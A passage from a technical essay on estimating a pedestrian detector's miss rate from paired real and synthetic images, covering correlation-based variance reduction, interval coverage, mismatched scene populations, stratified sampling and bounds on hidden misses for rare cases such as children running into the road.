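
For the first row, the variance formula predicts a saving of about 45 per cent. The actual saving was smaller, probably because Badithela and colleagues used stricter confidence intervals that remain valid for small samples. They raised the correlation by simulating each real starting position 20 times with slight shifts and averaging the scores, which requires no additional real trials. A tester could likewise render a pedestrian several times with slightly different noise and position, then average the scores.

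The last row is the most relevant to safety. The robot hardly ever failed in reality, and the simulation did not predict which of the few difficult objects would cause failures. A fixed weight of 1 would have doubled the variance. A detector good enough for a car also has few failures, and the renderer is useful only if it reproduces those particular failures.

Badithela and colleagues also found that the intervals from Luo's method can be too narrow. In tests on artificial data with a known average and 100 pairs, the intervals in some settings contained the true value less often than their stated confidence level, and the shortfall grew with the number of simulations. The tester has to estimate the correlation from the same few pairs, and an estimate that is too high makes the interval too narrow.

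An interval based on the normal distribution can fail when misses are rare. If the detector finds all the real pedestrians in 1,000 pairs, the estimated variance is zero and the interval shrinks to a point at 0 per cent. The tester must instead use the upper limit $3/n$, which is 0.3 per cent here. To support a limit of 0.01 per cent this way, the detector would have to find about 30,000 real pedestrians without a miss, however many synthetic images it has passed.

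### The same population of scenes

The correction is valid only if the pairs and the further synthetic scenes are random samples from the same population, and the claim is about that population. Suppose the pairs show ordinary traffic and have a synthetic miss rate of 1 per cent. Half of the further scenes resemble the pairs, while the other half take place at dusk and have a synthetic miss rate of 6 per cent, so the average across the further scenes is 3.5 per cent. With a weight of 0.7, the correction would raise the estimate by 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 percentage points, and the result would be neither the miss rate in ordinary traffic nor the rate at dusk.

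A less obvious mismatch may have affected the robot tests. The paired objects were toys from the laboratory, while the further objects came from an online collection of 3D models. In simulation, the program trained on seven objects and tested from four positions averaged 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the further ones, so the correction lowers the estimate of its real score from 0.83 to about 0.78. This improves the estimate if the lab's toys were easier than kitchen items in general, but introduces an error if the online models were harder for some other reason. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume the two collections were equivalent, because no large collection of real objects with matching models exists.

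The scenes must also be independent. A set of 1,000 pairs from 20 drives may contain little more information than 20 separate scenes, much as SMIRK's frames show the same walk ten times a second. The formula would then give a standard error that is far too small.

Suitable further scenes are also hard to find for a detector that works on single images. More recordings would be the natural source, but a tester who has them can run the detector on them directly and pay only for the labels. Luo and colleagues do not have this problem, because an old recording cannot show how new driving software would have steered. For a detector, the method makes most sense if the existing recordings come from a different camera. The tester could then render those scenes as they would look through the new camera, and record new pairs for only some of them.

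### Rare scenes

All these conditions are hardest to meet for the scenes people most want to simulate. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) notes that crashes and severe near-crashes are very rare even in datasets of millions of trips. If one pedestrian in 10,000 is a child running out from between parked cars, a random sample of 1,000 pairs has a 90 per cent chance of containing none. The estimate of the average miss rate would still be valid, because these children hardly affect it, but the detector could miss every one of them and still meet a requirement on the average miss rate.

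Simulating more of these children does not help, because there are no pairs of real and synthetic images to show how the detector reacts to real children like them. Luo and colleagues list both problems as limitations. Their method assumes random sampling, but developers often collect interesting or dangerous scenes on purpose. It also estimates only averages, while safety also depends on reliable performance in every condition.

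### Sampling by condition

Stratified sampling can solve part of this problem. The tester divides the ODD into conditions such as daylight and dusk, collects pairs in each condition, and estimates a miss rate for each one. The overall rate is the average of these estimates, weighted by how often each condition occurs on the road.

Suppose 5 per cent of pedestrians cross at dusk, and the detector misses 10 per cent of those. A random sample of 1,000 pairs contains about 50 dusk scenes, so the estimated dusk miss rate has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. If the tester records 500 pairs at dusk instead, the standard error falls to 1.3 points. Adding many more synthetic dusk scenes reduces it to just under 1 point if the correlation is 0.7. If the total stays at 1,000 pairs, fewer remain for daylight, and the estimate of the overall miss rate becomes slightly less certain, which a safety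 engineer would probably accept.

Weighting also corrects for a set of pairs or synthetic scenes that contains too many difficult cases, provided the tester knows how common each condition is in reality. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a similar result for data with a known difference in composition. Their method requires that the labelled data cover every kind of case in the target population, and that the relation between a case and its real outcome be the same in both. If nobody has recorded a pair with a child running into the road, weighting cannot make up for its absence. The pairs within each group must also be a fair sample of that group.

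Some researchers choose real tests as they go, so that each new one is as informative as possible. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) studies this for robots, with a budget of 100 real trials. A tester could similarly look for pairs where real and synthetic results are likely to differ. But such scenes would then be more common in the sample than on the road. To estimate a miss rate from the sample, the tester has to know how likely each scene was to be chosen and weight the results accordingly.

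### Stating a bound on the gap

For a group without pairs, the tester can explicitly assume a limit on hidden misses. How useful this is depends on the claim. If children running into the road make up one in 1,000 pedestrians, assuming that the detector misses all of them adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the estimated overall miss rate. But the same assumption puts the upper bound on the miss rate for these children at 100 per cent, which tells the tester nothing new.

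Suppose the safety case has to show that the detector misses no more than 5 per cent of these children. If the synthetic miss rate is at most 1 per cent, the tester has to justify a limit of 4 per cent for hidden misses, where the detector misses a real child but finds her synthetic twin. Realistic pictures and good results for adults at crossings are not enough to justify that limit, because they don't show how often hidden misses happen.

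Staged tests with dummies could provide some evidence. About 75 independent runs without a hidden miss would support the 4 per cent limit, since $3/75 = 0.04$, though only for dummies in the staged conditions. The synthetic images could then cover speeds, positions and clothes that nobody has staged, but the 5 per cent claim would hold there only if hidden misses are no more frequent than in the staged runs.
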